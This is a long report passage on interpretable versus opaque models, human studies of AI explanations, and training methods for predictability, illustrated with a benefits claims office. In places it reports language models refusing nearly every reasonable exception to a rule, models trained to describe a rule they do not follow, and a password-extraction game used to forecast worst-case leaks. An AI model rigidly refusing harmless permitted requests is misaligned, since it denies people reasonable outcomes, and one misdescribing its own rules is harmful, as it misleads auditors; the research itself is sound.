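| Two | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| Three | 97.1% | 88.8% |
| Four | 99.7% | 88.3% |

The accuracies exclude the 0.3% of cases that no rule covers, and the paper doesn't state whether the underlying rates come from training or test data. The curve is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the young people had not committed an offence, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right about 86% of the time. The opaque model is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than that, and the four rules achieve about two thirds of this gain.

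The first rule, as printed, predicts no delinquency for young people whose friends have never broken into a car or building and who have been attacked with a weapon. Those two conditions can hardly both hold for 84% of the sample, so someone probably coded or printed an answer the wrong way round. A careful reader can notice this mistake in a rule, but it would be much harder to find inside an opaque model.

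*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) provides better evidence because it measures curves on separate test data and averages them over five random splits. The user sets a minimum share of cases for the rules to decide, and the method searches a fixed collection of candidate rules for the short list that best balances accuracy and length while covering at least that share. In two datasets, one on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and one on whether people in Texas have a job, rules could decide about 70% of cases without making the system less accurate than the opaque model alone.

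Adding rules improved accuracy on a third dataset, about reoffending. In one example, three rules about age and earlier crimes decided 42.7% of cases and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) decided the rest, with overall accuracy of 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues think the rules keep the opaque model from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. They also predict mathematically what share of cases the rules should decide, but the prediction comes from a loose bound that they warn against using to choose the share in practice.

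If the opaque model is trained first, the rules can correct some of its mistakes. Training the rules first instead lets the opaque model concentrate on the cases the rules leave to it. This raised its accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points, though concentrating on them too heavily sometimes lowered it.

Routing could save the claims office some work, but the cases that rules can decide are likely to be the easy ones. If rules sorted 70,000 of the office's 100,000 letters, the remaining 30,000 would include most of the appeals that never use the word "appeal". The people who wrote those appeals would get no better explanation than before. But the office could concentrate its checks on the 30,000, and Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts review the cases left to the opaque model. The rules need review too, because one of their lists for employment predicts that older women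 have no job. The office's lawyers would want to know about a rule like that before anyone used it.

### What the scores leave out

An average score doesn't show who bears the errors or how much harm each error does. In the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a single cut-off score to flag people. The boosting machine then detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. An opaque model, XGBoost, had almost the same gap, so switching models would not have helped. The researchers nearly closed the gap by editing the parts of the boosting machine that involved sex and adjusting the scores for each group. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and they worked for the opaque model too. In both cases, the correction led to more false alarms.

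Benchmarks also measure little of the effort that goes into a good transparent model. Billa and colleagues found that searching for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as much computing time as fitting an ordinary one. For the claims office, staff time would probably cost more than computing. An analyst might spend weeks with clerks finding out which details distinguish an appeal from a complaint. An automated benchmark that tries 50 settings per method leaves out both the cost of those weeks and the accuracy they might add.

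The effect of changes after deployment is even harder to measure in advance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues built versions of their 2022 models using only questions that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. When they applied these versions unchanged to 430,755 people who answered the 2023 survey, every model lost less than 0.002. The full models also used questions, including one about sleep, that the 2023 survey no longer asked everyone. A clinic that started using a full model in 2022 would not have known which questions these would be, and the test doesn't show how well either kind of model would have performed without them.

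## Surveys and user studies on what people gain from transparency

The break-even example assumed that clerks would catch far more of a readable classifier's errors than of an opaque one's. Experiments give little support for a difference that large. People who can see how a model works are better at predicting its output, but they are often no better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Spotting a readable model's mistakes

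In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices. Most were given the predictions of a linear regression that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some also saw its coefficients, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The predictions were the same whether or not people saw the coefficients, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

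People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. For the one with three bathrooms and one bedroom, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people who couldn't, even though the bathroom coefficient caused the mistake.

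Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, some participants also saw a note flagging unusual apartments, and the transparent model's disadvantage almost disappeared. The claims office could likewise write a rule to flag unusual letters, and the rule would work equally well with an opaque classifier.

People also corrected the transparent model better when they had estimated every price before seeing it. But forming a judgment first may not help in every task. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested three ways of making people look at a pair of faces before they saw the AI's advice, and none significantly improved their overall performance. People who could ask for advice tended to ask when they were unsure, and then followed it more often than people who always saw it, whether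 the advice was right or wrong.

The amount a reader has to take in also matters. The eight-feature model with visible coefficients led to the worst price estimates in the first two experiments. In a separate study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and to predict how it would change if an input changed. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations grew. A clerk with a few minutes per case may therefore get little use from a model that a patient analyst can follow.

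The "black box" in the apartment study was an ordinary regression with its coefficients hidden, so the experiments tested what people do when they can see a model's workings. They did not test how people cope with the stranger mistakes a neural network might make.

Two recent studies of bike-rental forecasts are somewhat more encouraging. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a readable model worked had an average error of 108.75, against 115.90 for people who saw only its predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues deliberately weakened a readable model by training it on too little data. The 42 participants knew the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases, with feedback after each one. Half of these cases were chosen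 because the model did badly on them. On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 rentals, against the model's 121. They also identified 33% of the regions where the model was weakest, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The participants had unusually good conditions for learning, and they still missed two thirds of the weak regions. Everyone saw the same readable model, so we can't tell from the study how much they gained from seeing how it worked and how much from feedback. Some of the corrections may have come from common sense, since anyone can see that a model is wrong to predict more cycling in high winds. The office could give its clerks the same kind of practice with an opaque classifier, because feedback requires only the model's answers and the correct answers.

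### When explanations help

Many organisations keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether such explanations protect doctors from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

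The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that these heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

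Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help, but across 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. An organisation that tests explanations only against unaided staff will therefore overestimate their value.

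Explanations can help in some cases even when they don't help on average. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a case in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary. It reanalysed two experiments. In the first, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the second, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped because they added little to what people had already learned from the text and the AI's prediction.

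The claims office could apply this to the letters it receives. Highlighting can help a busy clerk notice a sentence she might have missed, such as one on page seven of a long letter where the claimant disputes a decision, but she learns nothing new from seeing half the words highlighted in a three-line letter.

An explanation can also mislead. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how accurately explanations described an AI's decisions and asked 200 people to predict those decisions from the explanations alone. People did worse when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but even fully correct explanations helped only some participants. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. A similar share outperformed it when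 given neutral explanations, and a smaller share did when given persuasive ones. Persuasive explanations may discourage human reviewers from disagreeing with the AI when an organisation wants them to.

### Learning when to rely on a model

Expertise alone offers limited protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

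Some agreement with bad advice is coincidental, however. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave a matching one in 29 of 51 cases. Physicians who had not seen it gave a matching one in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. An office that wants to know how much its clerks rely on a classifier would likewise have to compare clerks who saw its wrong outputs with clerks who did not.

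Instead of explaining each output, an organisation can teach staff where a model tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied why an earlier attempt at this had not made people more accurate when they answered exam questions with a language model's help. They suggest two measures for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching:

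coverage = errors in the group / all errors,

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

Suppose the office's classifier gets 4,000 letters wrong in a year, and 2,000 of those errors are on handwritten letters, of which there are 5,000. Handwriting has a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 2,000/3,000, or about 0.67. Stringham and colleagues treat a ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time.

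They then taught 20 people descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on various exam subjects. Before and after the lesson, participants read the same 20 questions and recorded whether they would use the model for each. Afterward, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating when the model would fail. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

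After the lesson, people gave different answers about when they would rely on the model, which is encouraging but does not show that their decisions improved. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and there was no control group that took the test twice without the lesson. Stringham and colleagues also point out that someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it herself.

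As models improve, there may be fewer failure patterns to teach users. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem on which GPT-3.5-turbo failed often enough to be worth teaching, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o they found only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Automatic methods for describing such patterns gave mixed results, so the office would do better to have experienced clerks check the descriptions before teaching them.

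Another option is to keep the clerk's judgment separate from the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that combines independent human and AI judgments against the usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's advice and an explanation. The combined judgments were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute. Clerks are much better than that at reading letters, but having them judge every letter independently would remove most of the savings from automation, so the office might do this only for cases likely to be appealed.

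### What auditors can do

Most participants in these experiments judged one case at a time, whereas an auditor can compare thousands and has time to investigate a suspicious pattern. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking which features matter most across a whole model, since a large effect of age or race may indicate bias, and then comparing the features behind correct and incorrect predictions. An auditor using this approach might have found that the biased pneumonia model relied on age, which a clinician looking at a single heatmap could easily miss.

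The checklist offers advice but doesn't test whether auditors succeed. Practical examples exist, such as the power engineers who helped Rudin's team, but such cases have no comparison group. Auditors can also learn a lot about a model without seeing its internals, by changing one input at a time. *Pando* (2026) proves a limit on how much access to a model's internals can improve predictions of its output, given what an auditor already knows from its answers and explanations. If those already reveal the rule the model follows, internal access adds nothing. It could be more useful when the explanations are false, and *Pando* includes some models trained to describe a rule unrelated to the one they follow.

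### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples from the US and the UK rated how important it was for AI to be understandable in twenty uses, with averages of 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher where the AI allocated something scarce.

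High stakes and scarcity usually occur together, so another study varied them separately within five uses, including the review of insurance claims. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. But when participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, they preferred accuracy on average, and more strongly when stakes were high or goods were scarce. The effects of stakes and scarcity on this preference were very small when each person saw only one combination of the two.

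The question may have favoured accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The second would be of little use to anyone. In the heart study, by contrast, the readable model was almost as accurate as the best opaque one.

Citizens' juries give people more time and information than surveys do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two UK juries of 18 people each, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. They chose between a fully explained system less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that matched them, and an unexplained one that outperformed them.

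| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors voted differently on criminal justice and stroke diagnosis, which both have very high stakes, and on jobs and donor kidneys, which are both scarce, so stakes and scarcity can't account for the votes. Their reasons for wanting explanations included helping people improve their future prospects and making biases easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant may be able to use an explanation in her next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. The claims office is similar to recruitment, because a claimant who knows why the office refused her can send a missing document or appeal. However, thirty-six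 jurors are too few to represent national opinion, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment.

People's approval of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey of 97 clinicians who rated heatmap explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. It also covers a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a similar visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

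The jurors were mostly concerned with people affected by decisions, but the experiments tested people who help make them. No participant was trying to overturn a decision about her own benefits or job, so the results can't show whether the right to an explanation helps people contest decisions. The claims office could find out by telling all claimants how it had categorised their letters, telling a random half the reason as well, and counting how many mistakes each group got corrected.

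## Experiments on making learned components more predictable by supervised training

Staff who often miss a model's mistakes in individual cases may cope better if they know beforehand which mistakes to expect. Supervised training can sometimes make a model more predictable. Researchers can measure at least four aspects of predictability: whether the model gives the same answer however someone words the question, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, whether it stays within limits set by its designers, and whether testers can forecast its worst failures before anyone relies on it. A model can have one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, a classifier that files every angry appeal as a complaint, whatever words the claimant uses, is consistent even though it misfiles those appeals.

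### The same answer to reworded inputs

An office that sorts letters with a language model gives it a written instruction with each letter, and a small change in the instruction can change the results. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning reduces this problem. The models judged whether a passage answered a search query. Choi fine-tuned them on 10,000 labelled examples, using one instruction per training run, and then tested them with ten other wordings of the same instruction. Each wording produced a ranking score between 0 and 1. The table shows the standard deviation of the ten scores, which is lower when the wording matters less.

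| Size of Qwen3 model | Before training | Trained with a short instruction | Trained with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training cut the two smaller models' sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71%. Before training, the smallest scored 0.20 with one wording and 0.48 with another. The largest was already fairly stable, and its change in sensitivity was not statistically distinguishable from zero under either training instruction, although the difference between the two instructions was. Average scores rose at every size, so the smaller models did not lose accuracy as they became steadier.

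Choi measured the spread of an average score, but wordings with the same average can still give different answers. If two wordings each misfile 4% of letters, but not the same letters, up to 8% of the post would change category when the office switched wordings. In a second task, about product searches, the 8-billion-parameter model also seemed to become more sensitive to wording after training when it wrote out its answer. This increase largely disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. An office should therefore test a model in the same way it will use it.

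*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a stricter measure, under which a model passes only if it succeeds on all ten closely related prompts. When the prompts specified a number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% on the ordinary measure to 88.0% on the strict one, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. Results can vary even when the prompt is identical. In *Beyond accuracy*, twelve language models each did the same medical assessment task three times. Several made no mistakes in one run and failed outright in another, so anyone who tested them only once could have ranked them among the best.

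The claims office can keep its instruction fixed but can't control how claimants write. Choi reworded only the instruction, not the passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning would make a classifier treat differently phrased appeals alike. The office could test this by asking clerks to reword a few hundred old letters without changing their meaning.

Unstable answers can also serve as a warning. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers had language models label texts using 64 versions of a prompt. Texts whose labels changed with the wording were often ones on which human coders disagreed, though the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied between models. The office could classify each letter using several wordings of the prompt and send it to a clerk whenever the labels differed.

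### Training on human judgments about exceptions

People also find a model easier to predict if it decides as they would. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared language models with 303 people in the US on ten scenarios, each with six levels, in which a rule seemed to give an unreasonable result. In one scenario, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the price ranged from $25 down to $10.01. At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy the flour. When a family's income was one dollar above the limit for welfare benefits, 79.1% would approve the benefits. Most of the models refused nearly every exception, however small.

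DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the participants' answers. They trained some versions on yes-or-no labels alone and others on answers with explanations, such as a remark that the extra cent hardly mattered. The table gives the average difference between the model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios |
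|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than labels did, although it was trained on only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 labels. The comparison isn't exact, because the label results cover four scenarios and the explanation results five. Gemini was trained on 303 examples of each kind and did slightly better with labels. Explanations may therefore matter most when there are few examples, or they may suit some models better than others. Both models' decisions also moved closer to people's in scenarios outside their training, and DiSorbo and colleagues found that the models had not merely learned to refuse less often. Prompting helped much less, since asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed its gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

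Whether this training makes a model more predictable depends on who is predicting. Before training, anyone who knew the rule could easily predict GPT-4o, because it almost always refused. After training, it was easier to predict for people who asked themselves what they would do. In a benefits office, being predictable from the rules usually matters more. If the rule book sets an income limit, a model that approves a family one dollar above it has broken the rule, no matter how many people sympathise with the family. The training would suit a step where the rules allow discretion, such as deciding whether to accept a late document.

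A model can also match people's overall acceptance rate without being predictable in individual cases. If 60% of people would accept a particular late document, a model that accepts such documents at random 60% of the time matches that rate exactly, but no claimant could predict the answer to her own request.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If the office's classifier is calibrated, about 90% of the letters it labels with a probability of 0.9 should have the right label. To check this, the office takes letters whose correct labels it knows, groups them by the model's confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share the model labelled correctly.

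Training with cross-entropy loss encourages calibration. Suppose 70% of letters of a certain kind are appeals and the model gives them all the probability p. Its average loss on these letters is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. But a large network can come close to memorising its training letters. Once it labels nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1, and so it becomes overconfident about new letters.

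Engineers often correct this with temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled letters kept out of training. If the raw scores are 4 for appeal and 0 for complaint, the model gives appeal a probability of 0.98. With T = 2, the probability falls to 0.88. The order of the categories stays the same, so every letter keeps its label.

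A calibrated model can still be useless. If 5% of letters are appeals, a model that gives every letter a 5% chance of being one is calibrated, but its scores don't separate appeals from other letters. The office also needs confidence to be lower on the letters the model gets wrong. This matters most for abstention, where the model passes its least confident letters to a clerk. Suppose the classifier misfiles 4,000 of 100,000 letters and the office sends the 10,000 least confident to clerks, about 40 each working day. If those letters include 2,400 of the errors, the model's error rate on the rest falls from 4% to 1.8%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they include only about 400 errors and the rate stays at 4%.

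A language model's verbal rating of a task's difficulty may be less informative than its internal probabilities. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam questions without solving them. They rated the hardest questions as hard, but their ratings of the others had little relation to how often they answered correctly. Adding misleading information did the most damage on questions the models had rated easy. An office that let a model abstain based on such ratings would miss many of the cases that needed a clerk.

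A separate model can determine when the main model should abstain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes this approach from estimates of a model's own uncertainty, because a separate predictor can work before the main model runs and can forecast outcomes other than correctness. The office could train a small readable model on past errors, using features such as handwriting, length and scan quality, to predict which letters the classifier will misfile.

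### Shortlists with a guaranteed success rate

Split conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. It leaves the model unchanged and needs only some labelled examples that played no part in training. Suppose the office sets aside 999 letters for this purpose and accepts shortlists that miss the right category 5% of the time. For each letter it calculates the score

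s = 1 − p(correct category),

which is high when the model gave the right category a low probability. The office arranges the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950

as its threshold. If the 950th smallest score is 0.80, the shortlist for a new letter contains every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. A letter with probabilities of 0.93 for appeal and 0.04 for complaint gets a shortlist of one, and the software can file it. A letter with 0.55 for appeal and 0.30 for complaint gets both, and a clerk decides.

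The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 letters and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new letter's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 950 smallest, in which case the right category is on the shortlist. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it is accurate, although a poor model produces longer shortlists.

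The 95% is an average over possible sets of 999 letters as well as over new letters. For the particular set the office drew, the true rate will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%. The 95% is also an average over shortlists of every length, so when a shortlist has only one category, that category may be wrong more than 5% of the time. If 60,000 of 100,000 letters get a single category and all 5,000 misses occur among them, the software will misfile 8.3% of the letters it handles alone. An office that cares mainly about those letters should measure their error rate directly.

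The average is even less informative about a particular group of claimants. If a tenth of the post is handwritten, the shortlists could contain the right category for 97% of typed letters and only 77% of handwritten ones, and the overall rate would still be 95% (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.95). The office can set separate thresholds only for groups it records, and it needs enough examples from each. With 99 handwritten examples, the true rate for handwritten letters could easily be 90% or 98%.

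Exchangeability fails when the kind of letters the office receives changes. If a new law leads thousands of people to appeal on grounds that none of the 999 letters mention, the 95% figure no longer applies. The office can also cause this failure by updating its threshold using only letters that clerks labelled because the model's confidence was low, since those letters are harder than ordinary ones. Labelling a random sample of all letters for the update avoids the problem.

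### Keeping a model within stated limits

Designers can sometimes build a model so that certain behaviour is impossible. A monotonic constraint, for example, prevents the output from falling when a chosen input rises. The office might use one to ensure that another month of unpaid rent never lowers a claimant's place in an urgency ranking. In boosted trees, the training program rejects any split that would violate the constraint and passes the resulting limits down to later splits. In a neural network, designers can allow only non-negative weights on the paths from that input and use activation functions that never decrease. The constraint then holds for every possible input, so nobody has to test for it.

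With such a constraint, the designers of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk could have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Because the records linked asthma to lower risk, training would probably have given it no effect, and the model would still not have treated asthma as dangerous. The constraint prevents one known mistake but can't supply the knowledge missing from the data. It also applies only when all other inputs are held fixed. A claimant who falls further behind on rent may also move to a cheaper address, and the change of address could lower her score by more than the arrears raise it. For raw inputs such as pixels, designers have no direction to impose.

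For letters and images, designers can instead supervise an intermediate step in the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether the writer disputes a decision, and then predicts the category from the concepts alone. Clerks label the concepts as well as the category, and training penalises errors in both. If the model gets a concept wrong, a clerk can correct it and see whether the category changes.

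This works only if the concept values carry no information beyond the concepts. If designers train both stages together and pass probabilities between them, the first stage can put extra information into the exact numbers, which researchers call leakage. For example, it might output 0.93 for typed letters that dispute a decision and 0.91 for handwritten ones, and the second stage could learn to treat the two differently. A clerk who reads "disputes a decision: 0.91" would not know that the last digit mattered, and correcting the value to 1 could change the category for a reason unrelated to the dispute. Passing only yes or no prevents most leakage, as does training the second stage on the clerks' own concept labels. Either change may reduce accuracy if the list of concepts omits something that the category depends on, and the drop is then a useful sign that the list is incomplete.

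### Proving limits after training

Verification means trying to prove that a finished network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers computed a table that scores five options (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) in each of many situations. Anyone can look up an entry, but the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of storage, which is a lot for computers certified for aircraft. Researchers at Stanford trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of about a thousand. The training labels were unusually good, because the table gives the intended answer for every situation it lists. But the networks also produce scores for situations between the listed ones, and comparing the networks with the table can't show whether they behave sensibly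 there.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked the networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit outputs its input, or zero if the input is negative. Once the program fixes which units output zero, the network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the rule. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by fixing a unit only when necessary, so a single calculation can rule out a huge number of combinations.

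Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. They proved that 42 networks never advise "no turn" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Nearly all of the 36 networks tested for another property violated it. That property required that "no turn" never receive the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This fault is more likely to cause a needless turn than a collision. A rule about which advice may follow a weak left turn failed on the single network tested, and the program ran out of time on some other checks. Ordinary testing could easily have missed these faults, because the inputs that trigger them may be a tiny part of the range.

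Each of these networks has only about 13,000 weights, while the smallest model in Choi's experiment has roughly 130,000 times as many. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units. Newer tools calculate bounds on each layer's output and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. They have verified image networks with millions of weights, but usually for a narrow property, such as whether a given picture keeps its label under any slight change. Proofs that cover a broad range of inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, remain practical mainly for much smaller networks, and large language models are far too large for them. Even with a small network, the claims office would face another obstacle, because no formula defines which sequences of words amount to an appeal.

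### Forecasting the worst failures

An office that tests a few thousand letters and then processes millions will probably see worse failures than any in its tests. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast these failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trained models to make the forecasts more accurate.

The method starts by giving every test input a risk score, which measures how close the model came to failing. For an appeal, this could be based on the probability p that the classifier labels it a change of address. The score is −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities. The tester then takes the highest scores, usually the top ten, and fits a straight line

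ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

where S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among n future inputs:

forecast = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the office tests 1,000 appeals. One in 100 has a p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Those values of p give scores of −1.93 and −1.53, so the score rises by about 0.4 each time appeals become ten times rarer. Two more steps along the line give a score of −0.72 for one appeal in 100,000, or a p of about 13%. The office would then expect the worst of its next 100,000 appeals to have a much higher p than any it had tested.

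The forecast can be wrong by chance because it uses only a few scores, or it can be wrong because the highest scores follow a curve rather than a straight line. The most serious error occurs when future inputs include a rare kind that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds and predicts too little risk. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, using the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

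A better forecasting formula can't solve this problem if common inputs provide no information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models. At each training step, they randomly split the inputs into a small test set and a large set representing future use. They fitted the line to the small set, compared it with the highest scores in the large one, and used the squared errors as the training loss. On its own, this procedure could make a forecast accurate by making the model worse. In one run, it reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore used only the parts of each update that lowered a risk score. Another part of the loss discouraged changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

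The main language experiment was a game in which a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them. Training the model to be more predictable reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the error itself about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so lower risk alone doesn't explain the improved forecast.

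The advantage was less clear in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. Schwarzer and Niekum's method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for better performance. When they also corrected each forecast afterwards, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training. Their method improved the agent's average performance and its worst results more than ordinary training did.

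Sometimes the training helped little or did damage. The first run on a model with 8 billion parameters reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to too little training and to a forecast with little room to improve, because the model was already almost certain to leak the password on many prompts. With a stronger instruction to keep the secret and newly generated attacks, the factor was at least 131 at every model size they tried. Early runs on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. Gentler training kept the replies normal and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, but forecasts for 7 of the 40 sets of new prompts did not improve.

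Training can also lower a model's risk score without making the model safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so training might have taught the model to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. Still, they trained only for kinds of failure they could sample. The claims office could use the method to forecast how badly its classifier will handle unusual appeals if its training letters contain some, but it would gain little protection against a kind of letter that nobody had thought to collect.

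### Whether more capable models fail more predictably

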